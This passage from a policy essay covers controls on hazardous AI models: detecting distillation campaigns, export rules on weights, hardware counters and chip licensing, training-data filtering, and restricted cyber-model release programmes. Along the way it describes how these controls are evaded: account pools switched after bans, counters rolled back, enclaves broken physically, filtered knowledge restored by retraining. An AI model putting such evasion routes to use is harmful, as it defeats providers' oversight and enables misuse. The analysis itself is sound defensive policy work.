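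A provider could also make the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives each answer, with harder puzzles for requests that seem to reveal more about the model. A stolen payment card can't replace that computation. But AI developers have plenty of computers to solve the puzzles, and the provider would have to recognise the revealing requests, which often look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when versions of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

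Providers can also make each answer less useful for training an imitation model. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which leaves an imitator with less to copy. Honest customers lose some ability to check how the model reached its answer, but the tradeoff seems reasonable. Unlike a cap, summarizing doesn't depend on linking accounts.

### Detecting a campaign

Distillation on this scale is easier to detect than one person looking for dangerous knowledge because it involves a larger share of accounts. In the earlier example, with one attacker among a million accounts, only about one in a thousand of the monitor's flags was correct. If 3,500 of the million accounts belonged to a distillation campaign, about 78% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, which Anthropic noticed in DeepSeek's February campaign,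 would help link the accounts.

The remaining errors still matter when the provider chooses a response. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators to make them less valuable as training data. In this example, about 1,000 honest customers would also get altered answers and might never find out why their software had stopped working properly. Anthropic can ask the holders of suspicious accounts to prove their identity, which at least gives an honest customer a chance to correct the mistake.

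Detection also has to be quick. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then Anthropic had already answered millions of requests. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. Bans can slow a campaign and make it more expensive, but the people running it keep the answers they have already collected.

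### Whether an imitation is as dangerous as the original

A stolen copy has every capability of the original, but an imitation may have only some of them, so the number of copied answers is a poor guide to how dangerous the imitation is. The companies in Anthropic's account mostly wanted coding, reasoning and the ability to use software tools, and even millions of answers about programming contain very little virology.

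Anthropic argues that this offers less protection than it seems to. In its research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers used to train it contained little about either subject. This is plausible, because a model may already have picked up facts about biology from public text, and better reasoning would help it use them. However, Anthropic published no figures or methods, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was or whether the distilled model came close to the original.

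The argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. Writing an exploit draws on the same skills as other difficult programming, and some imitators seek those skills directly. Zhipu built security challenges from public lists of software flaws and had another US company's leading model solve them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had tried Fable first but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Lawfare reports that Anthropic's June letter warned of Chinese companies reaching "Mythos Preview-level" cyber capabilities sooner. Those companies might well reach the same level later without copying.

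An imitator who lacked a rare piece of biological knowledge would still have to get an answer containing it from the original model. Classifiers that block such answers therefore protect against imitation as well as direct misuse, though only for the subjects they cover.

Safeguards don't carry over to an imitation model, which learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer trains it to. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo of foreign developers deliberately stripping out security measures. If the imitator then publishes the weights, nobody can limit their use. A somewhat weaker model without safeguards can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses.

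### Export rules on weights

A developer can also make copies lawfully, by sending its weights to a data centre or a customer abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations to any country, unless an exception applied. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, officials would normally approve licences for a list of countries such as Australia, Belgium and Canada, and normally refuse them for all others.

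The rule also covered some weights that developers produced abroad with chips made using US technology, according to another law firm, King & Spalding. It did not cover open-weight models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements. On 13 May, the new administration announced it was rescinding the rule, so the main controls never took effect.

The department used a different power for its June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone. Two weeks later the department let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights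 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The letter treated access to a model much like possession of its weights, and the legal basis for that is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Giving someone the weights probably counts as a release. But a customer who only queries the model never sees the weights, and the department has previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

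Distillation is the department's best counter-argument, since a customer with enough answers can reproduce some of what the model does. The essay replies that people can also work out source code from a compiled program, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat sharing the compiled program with a foreign national in the United States as an export. The comparison is fair for an ordinary customer but less convincing for one who collects 151 million exchanges. Still, the letter applied to every foreign user, regardless of how many questions they asked.

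At the end of 2026, no general US rule on exporting model weights appears to have replaced the January 2025 rule. The department can still send companies more letters quickly and without warning, but each letter binds only the company that receives it. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that the Anthropic order had not been reviewed by other agencies and had not needed to be.

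The European Union's main export law, the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, covers software and technology that companies send electronically, but its list of controlled items doesn't appear to include model weights as such. National authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item if they tell the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The EU's AI Act addresses theft by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with "adequate" cybersecurity. It sets no numerical limit on copies or on the data that may leave the provider's systems.

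## Metering the use of weights on someone else's hardware

An export licence controls who receives a model's weights, but not how often the recipient runs them. A developer might let a hospital run a hazardous model on the hospital's own computers, but only for 500 answers or one year. Software alone can't enforce such a limit, so hardware has to keep the count, in a building the customer controls.

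### A memory that releases one of two secrets

The simplest hardware of this kind is the one-time memory, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2008. It holds two secret keys, releases the one the user asks for, and never releases the other.

In this design, the device stores a single bit that starts at 0. At the first request, the device changes the bit to 1 and reads out the chosen key. At any later request, it finds the 1 and returns an error. The user may be able to see the bit but must not be able to change it. Hardware often leaks the data it processes, for example through its power consumption, so the device never reads the key that the user didn't choose.

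One such memory lets a user make a single choice between 0 and 1. To build a program that can run only once, the owner combines many memories with a garbled circuit, a method devised by Andrew Yao. The owner rewrites the program as a circuit of simple logic gates joined by wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1. The owner then gives every wire two random keys, one for each value, and encrypts each gate so that someone with one key for each of its inputs can recover one key for its output.

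Take a circuit with a single gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its input wires have the keys A0 and A1, and B0 and B1. Its output wire has C0 and C1. The owner gives the user four encrypted entries in a random order:

| Keys needed to open the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A0 and B0 | C0 |
| A0 and B1 | C0 |
| A1 and B0 | C0 |
| A1 and B1 | C1 |

The owner puts A0 and A1 in one memory, and B0 and B1 in another. A user who wants to enter 1 and 0 takes A1 from the first memory and B0 from the second. Together, these open only one of the four entries, which contains C0, and a list from the owner shows that C0 means 0. The user can copy the four entries freely, but trying a different input would require A0 or B1, which the memories no longer release.

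In a larger circuit, the key from one gate helps open an entry in the next. A program with an *n*-bit input needs *n* memories, however many gates it has.

A user could also read some of the memories, study the circuit and only then choose the rest of the input. The standard security proof for garbled circuits doesn't cover this, because it assumes the user chose the whole input beforehand. Goldwasser and colleagues fixed this by making each memory also release a random bit, whichever key the user picks. Together, these bits disguise the final answer, so the user can't read it until they have used every memory.

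### From one use to many

To allow *k* uses, the owner can prepare *k* one-time programs, each with fresh keys and its own memories, which takes *kn* memories in total. At four bytes per token, a 500-token question is 16,000 bits long, so a budget of 500 questions would take 8 million memories. With two 16-byte keys in each, they would hold only 256 MB.

The bigger problem is the size of the program. In this construction, the garbled circuit is about as large as the longest computation it may have to perform. A model that uses all of its trillion weights does roughly two trillion arithmetic operations for each token. Even at 100 bytes per operation, which is far too low, the circuit for one token would take up 200 TB, compared with 1 TB for the weights. An answer of 1,000 tokens would need a 200,000 TB circuit, which the customer could use only once.

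Goldwasser and colleagues also considered a shielded processor that holds a decryption key, runs the program itself and counts the runs. This keeps the program small, but the hardware has to be much more complicated. The processor also uses its secret key at every step, so the key has many more chances to leak.

### Counters on real devices

Systems closer to practice mostly rely on some form of shielded processor. They differ in what they count and in who holds the key:

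| System | What it counts | Who or what holds the key | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query counter in a secure enclave (2018) | Answers | The enclave on the customer's machine | The enclave returns an error |
| Passcode counters in phones and cloud services (2022) | Wrong passcodes | Security hardware in the phone or data centre | The hardware erases the key |
| Weights locked to particular chips (2024) | Nothing | The chip, whose physical traits serve as the key | There is no allowance to use up |
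| Encrypted weights in commercial use | Nothing, unless the owner adds a counter | The owner, who releases it to approved machines | The owner withholds the key at the next start |

**Enclave counters.** *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) puts the counter in a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed to keep code and data hidden from the computer's owner. The customer starts the enclave, which creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The processor signs a statement of exactly which code the enclave is running. The model's owner checks this statement, encrypts the weights so that only that enclave can decrypt them, and limits the number of answers. Before each answer, the enclave compares its counter with the limit.

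The customer's questions never leave their machine, so the enclave could compare a new request with earlier ones without showing either to the provider. This would answer part of the privacy objection to monitoring. Hanzlik and colleagues ran defences against model copying in this way. However, their design also lets customers inspect the enclave's code to confirm that it doesn't send their data anywhere, and an attacker could inspect the code to learn what a monitor looks for.

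They tested the system on image-recognition models, which took 1.55 to 2.16 times as long to run as without protection. Intel's enclaves at the time left only 90 MB of protected memory for an application, far too little for a large language model. Newer AI chips have their own protection. A comparison in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) lists it for Nvidia's H100 and H200 but not for the older A100.

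MLCapsule has another mode that keeps the counter off the customer's hardware. The customer sends the owner a short fingerprint of each question that reveals very little about the question itself. The owner signs the fingerprint, and the enclave answers only questions with a valid signature, so the owner can count signatures on its own computers. The customer has to stay in contact with the owner, but that seems a reasonable requirement for a hazardous model.

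In a 2022 blog post, *One-Time Programs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that to his knowledge nobody had built the memories that Goldwasser and her co-authors proposed. He and four colleagues looked for a substitute in hardware that people already own. Phones and cloud backup services can store a key behind a passcode, count wrong guesses and erase the key after too many. Green uses Apple's term for this, "counter lockbox".

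Two lockboxes can imitate a one-time memory. The owner puts the first secret in a lockbox with passcode 0 and the second in a lockbox with passcode 1, allows one guess at each, and shuffles the lockboxes. An honest user who wants the first secret enters 0 in both. One opens, and the other erases its key. A cheating user enters 0 in only one lockbox. Half the time it opens, and the user can then enter 1 in the other and get both secrets.

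More lockboxes make cheating harder. The owner can split each secret into 40 pieces, all of which are needed, and spread them over 80 shuffled lockboxes. A cheater has to identify every lockbox correctly, because one wrong guess permanently erases a piece. The chance of success would be one in six with four lockboxes, and is about one in 10²³ with 80.

Green and his colleagues also found ways to use fewer lockboxes. In principle, several thousand would be enough for a program with an input of any length, though one of the techniques this requires isn't yet practical. Even with fewer lockboxes, the owner still has to send a garbled circuit, which would be enormous for a language model.

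**Weights locked to chips.** Clifford and her co-authors tied models to particular hardware without counting how much the models are used. For "soft" locks, they trained a model to work poorly in number formats that only unauthorised chips would need. Undoing that takes about as much effort as fine-tuning the model. For "hard" locks, they scrambled the weights using a measurable trait of the authorised chip, such as how many clock cycles it takes to do a series of additions.

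The clock measurement provides at most 20 bits of key, or about a million possibilities, and chips of the same family can share the same value. A thief could therefore get the key by buying a chip with the same value. Traits that differ between individual chips make much better keys. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security alone. A lock could still make a stolen file less convenient to use, but it would not limit how long the authorised customer can run the model.

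Companies already run encrypted models on customers' premises. Since 2025, for example, Google has offered its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, using Nvidia chips that protect data and code during use. In such systems, the machine usually proves what software it is running, and a key service then releases the key that decrypts the weights. The model's owner can end access by withholding the key the next time the machine starts. A machine that is already running may continue until then, so the owner also needs a timer or counter in the protected software.

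### Turning back or breaking the counter

An enclave loses its working memory when the power goes off, so it saves its state, including the counter, in an encrypted file on the customer's disk. The customer can't read or alter that file but can keep an old copy and restore it when the allowance runs out.

Hanzlik and colleagues point to hardware counters as a way to stop customers from restoring an older saved state. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises a counter that can't go down and writes the new number into the file. On restarting, it rejects any file with an older number. The enclave has to raise the counter before it releases the answer, or the customer could take the answer and switch off the power before the counter goes up. An honest customer whose power fails between the two steps would lose an answer.

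Physical attacks are harder to prevent. When Hanzlik and colleagues published their system, they warned that a recent attack had made the Intel enclaves in their prototype unfit for real use. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that current Intel and AMD enclaves are also vulnerable. Their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, and it undermines the proofs that owners check before they release a key. Intel and AMD do not intend their enclaves to stop physical attacks of this type.

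That position is reasonable for the main commercial use of enclaves, in which a customer rents a machine in a guarded data centre and wants to keep its data from the operator. With a metered model, the enclave has to stop the machine's owner, who can spend months alone with it.

An attacker who breaks the enclave may also get the weights themselves, which would harm the owner much more than a few extra answers would. The owner should therefore count each metered machine as another holder of the weights when estimating the chance of a leak.

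### Chips that need a licence

A government could instead meter the chips. In 2024, researchers at RAND and, separately, James Petrie proposed offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The chip records how much it has been used. When the allowance runs low, its owner asks for another, and the regulator signs a licence for that chip only. The chip checks the signature, adds the new allowance and records the licence so that nobody can use it twice. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection.

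Petrie's version would be installed as a firmware update, a change to the low-level software that controls the chip. The chip must run only genuine firmware, block a return to older versions, and have protected memory for the record of licences. He concluded from public documents that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have these features, and estimated that existing chips might support licensing within a year. He acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat the licensing, though repeating them on thousands of chips would be difficult.

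That is some protection against a secret project to train a large model, but much less against someone who wants to run a stolen one, which might take only 13 chips. Suppose each chip is licensed for 30 days of continuous use and the 13 together produce 1,000 tokens a second. The thief could get about 2.6 million 1,000-token answers before the licences ran out, while a decomposition attack may need only six.

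If the regulator renews licences routinely, they limit only the rate of use. They cap total use only when the regulator refuses to renew them, and to do that it has to know which chips are being misused. The chip also counts all work the same way, whether its owner is modelling the weather or running stolen weights.

A licence that ends on a fixed date needs a clock, and the customer controls the computer's clock. A signed message from a time server isn't enough by itself, because it proves only that a certain time has passed, and the customer can keep showing the chip the same old message. The chip can prevent this by sending the server a new random number each time and accepting only a reply that includes it, but then it has to be online. Limiting the number of uses instead avoids the need for a clock, which Goldwasser and colleagues list as an advantage of their one-time programs.

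US lawmakers have focused on locating chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require location-tracking technology or a way to shut chips off remotely. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes it as mandating location verification, but the committee's text leaves the method open. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of a security mechanism, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

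Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that a company could move chips before an inspection it expected. She also criticises the deadlines, which would make basic mechanisms compulsory within a year of enactment, compared with 180 days in the 2025 draft. The Commerce Department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them. If this law ever led to expiring licences, they would probably be among the stronger mechanisms and might not be introduced until the end of 2030.

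By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. The bill would require exported chips to have "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the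 United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland reports can track chips' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, but it doesn't show that tracking would withstand tampering by a smuggler.

### Quantum programs that count their own uses

A customer can restore an old counter because ordinary data can be copied. If the counter depended on an unknown quantum state, which nobody can copy, the customer couldn't save a copy to restore later.

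Gunn and Movassagh's proposed quantum tokens each allow one run, so 500 questions would take 500 tokens. In *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications*, Liu, Raizes and colleagues (2026) instead describe a program that allows *k* runs and retains information from earlier runs. One use they suggest is providing access to a powerful AI model.

The customer holds a scrambled program and a quantum token that can sign only one message. For each question, the customer creates the next token, which comes with a serial number, and uses the current token to sign the question together with that number. The program checks the signature, returns the answer, raises the counter and issues a signed record of the new count that works only with the next token. After *k* questions, the program stops answering. The customer can't return to an earlier count, because that would require signing a second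 question with a used token.

The size of what the owner sends grows slowly, as a power of the logarithm of *k*, the number of uses. Going from a thousand uses to a million only doubles the logarithm. The program can also deduct a different amount for each question from a total budget and stop when the budget runs out, so an owner could in principle deduct more for answers that reveal more.

In one version, a customer can pass on unused runs by sending ordinary messages. That would be convenient for a software seller, but with a hazardous model it would let an approved customer give the remaining runs to someone the developer had never checked.

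Liu and colleagues prove that a customer with the program can do no more than someone using an ideal service that answers a single chain of questions. The proof assumes that everyone can run the scrambled program but nobody can learn anything by looking inside it. They leave a version without this assumption to future work. Earlier impossibility results show that such a version can't provide their full guarantee unless the definition changes. Predictable answers are a problem for this scheme, as they are for Gunn and Movassagh's tokens.

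Nobody could deploy such a program today. Like those tokens, it needs quantum storage that customers don't have, and the known methods of scrambling software are far too slow for anything as large as a language model.

### Programs that people can learn from their answers

Even a perfect counter can't limit the use of a program if the permitted answers reveal enough to rebuild it. Suppose a program multiplies each of ten inputs by its own secret number and adds up the results. Entering 1 for one input and 0 for the rest reveals that input's secret number, so ten answers are enough to rebuild the whole program, and a limit of 500 answers would not protect it.

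Cryptographers call a program unlearnable if nobody can reconstruct it from its answers in a realistic amount of time. Quantum copy protection would let a customer run a program any number of times but not duplicate it. Gunn and Movassagh note that, under an idealised assumption, this is possible for every unlearnable program. It can't work for a learnable program, because the customer can use the program's answers to write a new copy.

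A large language model is far from learnable in the strict sense. At four bytes per token, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens contain 2 MB of text, while the weights in the earlier example take up 1,000,000 MB. But an attacker rarely needs the whole model. Distillation can copy some of its skills, and one answer can reveal a dangerous fact. Hanzlik and colleagues' security proof does not rule out this kind of learning. It shows that a customer with the enclave learns no more about the model than a customer of an online service, who can also learn from the answers.

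### Leaving knowledge out of open-weight models

Openly released weights carry no counter, so the developer's remaining option is to limit what the model knows before releasing it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, with no measured loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the removed subject. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps of such retraining, but the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens of text.

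This is a large improvement, but the attack still took little compute. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second. The test therefore doesn't show how well the models would resist someone who trained them for several weeks on many chips. Finding the training text may be a greater obstacle than compute, because the attacker has to supply the knowledge that the developer left out.

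The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in a prompt. An attacker who has the right scientific papers could give them to the model and ask for help understanding them. Filtering is better protection against a novice who doesn't know what to look for.

Training-data filters make mistakes, and a developer can't check trillions of words by hand. Shilov and colleagues, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), tried to make these mistakes less harmful by training the model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in particular weights, which the developer then deletes. They tested the method on small models, treating Wikipedia's biology articles as the unwanted material. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as restoring it after a standard method of making a finished model forget.

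Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Removing tokens preserved more of the models' other knowledge for the same loss in medicine. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest filtered models performed about as well in medicine as unfiltered ones trained with 7,000 times less computing power. These models were far smaller than the leading open-weight models, so it isn't certain that the trend continues at that size.

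Filtering is less promising against cyberattacks, because a developer can't leave out programming without ruining the model for most of its users. Even in biology, filtering protects an open-weight model only until one person retrains it on the missing knowledge and publishes the result for others to use.

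## Restricted release and the value of delay

Restricted release means offering a model, or its least guarded version, only to approved users. It delays wider access to a capability but can't prevent it forever, because other developers eventually match the model and some of them publish their weights. The delay is useful only if defenders use the time. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI tried restricted release with models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

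### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners that received access instead, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software.

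Anthropic restricted the release because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Attackers with access to the model could presumably have found the same flaws.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new members included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The programme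 reached at most about 0.1% of them.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a guarded version, to the public on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). An older model handles the cybersecurity and biology requests that Fable 5 blocks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). From then on, the main thing Anthropic reserved for approved users was access without those blocks. This is a weaker restriction, because outsiders who previously had no access to the model can now try to trick the classifier.

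In August, Anthropic began giving more customers Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Companies on its enterprise plan could have the model scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. But anyone can download open-source code and submit it for scanning, so the service also needs to check whose code it is.

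### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given approved security teams less restricted versions of its Opus and Sonnet models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Existing Glasswing members moved to the least restricted of three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users allowed | Test operations completed |
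|---|---|---|---|---|
| No membership | Code review, repairing known flaws | No application needed | No programme limit | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | 67.6% |

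The last column comes from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5.5. The model had five attempts at each of ten multi-stage cyber operations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the figure for Specialized Access is the model's success rate with no safeguards.

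Red Team members therefore did as well on these tasks as someone using a model without safeguards. Classifiers still block them from some actions, such as deploying ransomware. But for most attack work, protection depends on whom Anthropic admits and whether it later notices misuse.

The checks vary by tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number and describe their security work. They must also attest to security controls, which for the two higher tiers include background checks and company-controlled devices. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

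A security firm that wants Red Team Access can support its application with one of several kinds of evidence, such as recent credit for finding a publicly listed flaw. A skilled attacker with a registered company might well have such credit. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and anyone it turns down can apply again after seven days. Fast decisions help small defenders but leave little time for investigation.

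### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI calls its equivalent programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, "an identity and trust-based framework". The Decoder describes three levels of access for GPT-5.5. The public got the standard model, verified defenders got looser filters, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused far fewer requests and was meant for authorised attack testing. At first, only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

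According to IT Brief New Zealand, individuals who use OpenAI's most permissive models must turn on extra account security, while organisations can attest that their staff use phishing-resistant logins. Botcrawl, a security blog, reports that individuals could seek access to the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber by verifying their identity online, and companies could apply through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers whose requests it couldn't see, such as those who don't let it keep data or who use its models through another company's platform.

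OpenAI has taken the same approach with GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions and with GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved users can get.

### Limits on people, not on answers

None of these programmes appears to cap how much an approved user can get in total. They control who is admitted, and then place limits on people, accounts and speed.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing. The credits subsidised use but did not cap it, because a member that used them up could pay for more. Anthropic set a price of $125 per million output tokens for use after the research preview. At that price, and ignoring the cost of input, the credits would buy 800 billion output tokens, or about 16 billion for each of 50 organisations.

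The caps of 75 and 25 users are strict. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it removes someone. The caps limit how many people could misuse the model or have their login stolen, but each user can keep asking questions for as long as the organisation pays. Subscribers on Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their allowance, which refills each week, on the Mythos and Fable models.

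Anthropic's published rules set no expiry date for membership. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time for activity that violates its policies, but only if it notices the activity. A fixed renewal date would instead require members to show again that the same team was doing the same work, and it would also remove forgotten accounts.

Members who use API keys have to replace them at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys. This limits the damage from theft. Criminals used one company's stolen key for about three weeks. Under the seven-day rule, they would have had a week at most, unless they had also stolen the replacement.

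By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' requests for 30 days to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But some customers who already had a no-retention agreement can use Mythos without having their requests kept. The company plans to let these customers store the data themselves while Anthropic's software checks it for misuse. Until then, it can't compare their requests over time, even though they have access to some of its least restricted models.

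Unauthorised access to Mythos was reported in 2026. Anthropic's May and June Glasswing updates and its August announcement don't discuss these reports, so we can't use them to judge what anyone obtained. In any case, the risk of account misuse grows with membership, since each new organisation adds people whose logins could be stolen.

### What ending access achieves

Ending a user's access prevents new answers but doesn't take back the ones they already have. By the time Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the June suspension of both models, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had already used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The suspension couldn't undo those findings. That was good in this case because defenders needed them, but a malicious partner would have kept their findings too.

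Stolen knowledge of a software flaw loses value once people repair it. Suppose the provider bans a member who has collected 20 working exploits, and software makers then fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. Five exploits would still work after four months, and about two after seven.

That assumes the software makers know about the flaws. If only the banned member has found them, nobody will be fixing them. Defenders who scan the same code with the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, but may miss some.

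A provider that has kept a banned user's conversations can see which flaws the model found and warn the software makers. This is the closest the provider can come to recalling the model's answers, but it works only if the provider kept the user's data and acts before deleting it.

### How long the delay lasts

The head start ends when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

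Anthropic's forecast was longer. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The two figures can differ because Anthropic was forecasting what other companies can build, while Epoch's estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones.

In principle, the delay is the shortest of several times:

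delay = min(time until an equal open-weight model, time until an equal model on open sale, time until a leak or theft)

Restricted release prevents customers from misusing a model until an equally capable one is available elsewhere with weak safeguards. It does little to postpone that, except by making the model harder to steal or imitate. If a competitor starts selling an equally capable model to the public with weak safeguards after one month, the delay is one month, even if open-weight developers are much further behind.

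Anthropic's releases show how quickly capabilities can reach a wider market, even when only one company is involved. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the test of cyber operations with its safeguards removed, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on. Those safeguards blocked every attempt by a non-member in Anthropic's tests, but they are now the only barrier between ordinary customers and the capability.

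Defenders who join a programme late also get a shorter head start. In the table's illustrative scenarios, attackers get an equally capable model four or seven months after 7 April, and defenders fix half of their remaining flaws every two months once they have access.

| Defender gets access | Flaws fixed if the delay is four months | Flaws fixed if the delay is seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April (launch partners) | 75% | 91% |
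| 2 June (first large expansion) | 53% | 83% |
| 6 October (three-tier programme) | None | 31% |

The lag estimates don't show that attackers had such a model by August or November, and defenders outside the programme could use weaker public models in the meantime. But the comparison does show that defenders who are admitted late can benefit less from a delay. A small water company that joined in October might have got little from a delay that was long enough for Microsoft.

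### How much difference patching makes

The percentages for the launch partners come from a simple formula. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, then after *t* months

share fixed = 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

If defenders take two months to fix half of the remaining vulnerabilities (*h* = 2 months), they fix 75% in four months and 91% in seven. If *h* were six months, they would fix only 37% in four months and 55% in seven. Patching speed therefore matters about as much as the length of the delay.

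Even fixing 91% of flaws can leave a system exposed, because an attacker needs only one or two. Suppose a system has five serious flaws and defenders are equally likely to have fixed any of them. At the faster rate, the chance that at least one remains is 76% after four months and still 37% after seven.

The formula also assumes that people fix more flaws each month when more are waiting. Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, may instead have a fixed amount of time. If a project receives 50 reports of flaws a month and can repair 20, it will have repaired 80 of 200 after four months and 140 of 350 after seven. Both are 40%, while the number waiting has grown from 120 to 210. A longer delay wouldn't raise the percentage unless the maintainers also got more help.

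A patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. Publishing one also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a capable model can quickly use that to write an exploit. Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The industry usually waits around 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users can update, but a model that can work out the flaw from the patch leaves them less time.

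### Evidence on patching speed

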